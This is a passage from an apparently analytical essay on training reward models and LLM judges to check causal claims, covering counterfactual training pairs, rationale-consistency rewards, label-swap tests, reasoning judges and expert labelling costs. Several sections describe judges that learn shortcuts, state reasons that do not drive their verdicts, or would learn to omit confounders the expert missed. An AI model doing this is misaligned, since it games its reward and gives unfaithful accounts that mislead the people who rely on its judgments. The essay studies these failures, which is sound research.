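They report that this improved accuracy on two sets of problems. The formula has the same form as the one that averages over ranks in the support-staff example. It treats style as a confounder in the judge's scores, but the corrected judge could still overlook seniority as a confounder in the manager's figures.

### Pairs that hide a confounder

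A developer could adapt CROME's altered answers by taking a sound causal explanation and removing the confounder. Suppose the prompt contains the full support-staff table. The sound answer includes the facts that most of the assistant's users are senior and that the assistant makes no difference among staff of the same rank. The altered answer leaves out rank, and its conclusion is that the assistant adds 12 tickets a day.

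On their own, such pairs would teach a shortcut. The altered answer is always shorter, more confident and silent about other factors, so a reward model could learn to favour any answer that mentions a confounder. Using the same two answers with a second prompt, under which the other answer is right, would remove this shortcut:

| What the prompt adds to the table | Answer that should win |
|---|---|
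| The company drew users by lottery within each rank, with more places for senior staff. | "The assistant has no effect. Users close more tickets because most of them are senior." |
| The company drew users by lottery when everyone was junior, and the promotions came later. | "The assistant adds about 12 tickets a day." |

Each answer is the better one in one comparison and the worse one in the other, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly half of these comparisons right, whatever it had learned about length, hedging or confounders.

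A model might still learn to predict the label from a few words in the prompt. The models trained on Corr2Cause had a similar weakness. A fair test would need new wording and kinds of error absent from training, such as reverse causation.

Encouragingly, the reward models trained in CROME scored higher on RewardBench than the language models that wrote their training pairs, by 2.9 points with one writer and 2.2 with another. Deleting a confounder from an explanation is probably easier than noticing that one is missing, so a language model that is a mediocre judge of explanations might still write useful pairs. However, someone would have to establish that the original explanation was sound, and CROME's training data did not include pairs of this kind.

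### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge could reject the 12 tickets because the answer was short. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often a judge's reasons match those of human experts. They used a set of answer pairs for which experts had written down why they preferred one answer. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate reasons, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven of them. Each judge had to list five reasons before its verdict, and another model matched these with the expert's, using each reason at most once. If Sₖ is the total matching score for case k and Hₖ is the number of reasons the expert gave, then

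$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The expert preferred the second answer, partly because the first exceeded the limit and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3 chose the same answer and found three of the expert's four reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second answer but found none of the four reasons, instead praising the answer's emojis and its statement that it was within the limit.

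Among 19 models, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. The best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. This understates how good the judges are, because a valid reason that the expert didn't mention gets no credit. A judge limited to five reasons could also score at most 0.71 when the expert gave seven.

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward for both the verdict and the reasons. The reward for reasons is higher when the matching ones come early in the list:

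$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i\,\text{matched}} \frac{\text{matches among the first } i \text{ reasons}}{i}$$

Suppose the expert gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The judge scores (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42 if its verdict is right and 0 if the verdict is wrong. The table compares this method with training on verdicts alone. The benchmark figures are for the larger of two models.

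| | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (subtle errors and style) | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench (hard knowledge and reasoning) | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Rationale consistency | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

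Training the judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Training it on reasons as well improved both its reasons and its verdicts, which is a strong case for collecting reasons. But the improvement hardly carried over to creative writing, which the training data did not cover. Consistency there ended only 0.01 above its starting point. Training a judge to check causal reasoning would therefore probably require examples of causal reasoning.

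The experts would also have to notice the causal errors. Suppose an expert gave four reasons but overlooked a confounder. A judge that listed two of those reasons would get a reward of (1/1 + 2/2)/4 = 0.50. If it listed the confounder first and then the same two reasons, its reward would fall to (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29, so training would teach it to leave out what the expert had missed.

### Do the stated reasons drive the verdict?

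When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. So a judge can write good reasons without basing its verdict on them. *Faithful or Fabricated* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined whether irrelevant labels change a judge's verdicts and reasons. Five small open models compared two summaries that were paraphrases of each other. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program, then swapped the labels.

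Judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed that verdict 76 to 85 percent of the time when the researchers corrected swapped labels, even though the texts stayed the same. Some of these changes may be a reaction to being asked again, because the swapped labels alone hardly moved these judges towards the text the labels favoured.

A stricter procedure reduced the reversals to between 5 and 22 percent. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with a quotation to support each one. It can't edit the notes afterwards, and it must score the summaries from the notes alone. This also helped when the researchers rewrote one summary in a more confident tone, which is relevant to causal overclaiming:

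| Procedure | Rise in verdicts for the confident version (points) |
|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief explanation | 4–11 |
| Assessment on the four criteria, without fixed notes | 8–14 |
| Evidence first, in fixed notes | 0–2 |

However, the evidence-first judges called 82 to 94 percent of the unlabelled pairs a tie. These ties were correct because the summaries had the same content, but a judge that called every pair a tie would have looked even more reliable. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the procedure helps a judge tell good answers from bad ones.

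Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same. Their distances of 0.75 to 0.81 are hard to believe because unrelated texts would usually score about 0.5 on the scale they define.

Researchers could directly test whether a verdict depends on the reasons given by editing the notes. If it does, changing "ignores who received the assistant" to "accounts for who received the assistant" should raise the score. Tapwal and colleagues varied the labels and the style of the summaries, so the effect of the notes is still unknown.

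### Does a stronger judge solve the problem?

Letting a judge reason before its verdict can make it much more accurate. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench. The table shows the accuracy of the largest, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Section | No reasoning | No reasoning, with a rubric | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
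| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised the average score by 10.5 points while using less than twice the computation. It also made verdicts more consistent when one answer was padded. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50 percent on difficult chat even with reasoning, so a judge seems to need some basic ability before reasoning helps.

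The gain was largest for mathematics and code, where a judge can work out whether an answer is right. On safety, a detailed rubric helped more. To assess causal claims, a judge may need both a rubric that directs it to the comparison group and to how people came to receive the treatment, and reasoning to apply that rubric.

Results are much weaker where experts have to weigh uncertain evidence. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked 19 models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60 percent of 92 pairs. Researchers agreed with the preference labels an estimated 77 percent of the time, or 83 percent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing.

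More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48 to 60 percent, but the other leading models did not improve consistently. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Given its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Those pairs compared answers to the same prompt, as a reward model has to do. But Baig and colleagues found that the models favoured the proposal that answered the prompt more directly. The researchers had been told to disregard directness, but a chatbot's reward model would often be right to favour it.

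*TASTE* probably makes the causal task look harder than it is. In the discussions between researchers, 23 percent of disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, and 21 percent from different views of what makes a proposal good. The question of whether a comparison of two averages supports a causal claim has a more definite answer. RewardBench probably makes the causal task look easier than it is, because its mathematics and code have answers that a judge can derive from the prompt.

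### Who could supply the labels

A training example for causal reasoning would need two answers to a prompt that contains the evidence. It would also need a label for the better-supported answer, the specific reason for that label, and a second prompt for which the other answer is better supported. Epidemiologists, econometricians and others who assess causal evidence for a living could write these examples, but their time is expensive.

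*TASTE* shows roughly how much time expert labelling takes. Four researchers each assessed 45 prompts, with three proposals per prompt. For every five prompts, each researcher spent 90 minutes working alone and 60 minutes in discussion. That adds up to 90 hours for 92 usable pairs, or about one expert hour per pair. Baig and colleagues paid professional rates but don't report the amount. At an assumed $100 an hour, 1,000 pairs would cost roughly $100,000. At the same pace, one person working full-time would need almost 400 years to label the 700,000 pairs in the original *RRM* data.

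Less time would probably produce worse labels. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, and 17 percent of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal. A commenter on LessWrong objected that even the full procedure in *TASTE* allowed only about ten minutes per proposal. Wang and colleagues, who had three annotators assess each of 350 pieces of creative writing, also had to discard the cases on which the annotators disagreed. That left 207, or about one usable case for every five assessments.

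Existing expert judgments would be cheaper. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and uses the peer reviewers' soundness scores as labels. Reviewers often object that a paper lacks a comparison or hasn't ruled out an alternative explanation, but a soundness score also covers many other faults, so someone would have to extract the causal objections from the written reviews. The cancer-trial abstracts that researchers rewrote to remove exaggeration are closer to what is needed, but the 30 pairs are enough only for a small test.

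Programs could label far more pairs than experts can. A simulator like the one for advertising campaigns has the true cause of every case on record, so it could label unlimited pairs at almost no cost, including the reversed prompts. It could also compute the right answers to questions about what would change the outcome. To train the judge to find contradictions, a developer could insert conflicting statements into sound answers and have the judge quote both, which a checker that extracts and pairs passages also has to do. However, a judge might learn only the simulator's limited range of causes and phrasing. Experts' limited time would therefore be most useful for testing whether a judge trained on simulated cases can also assess explanations that people and chatbots write about real ones.
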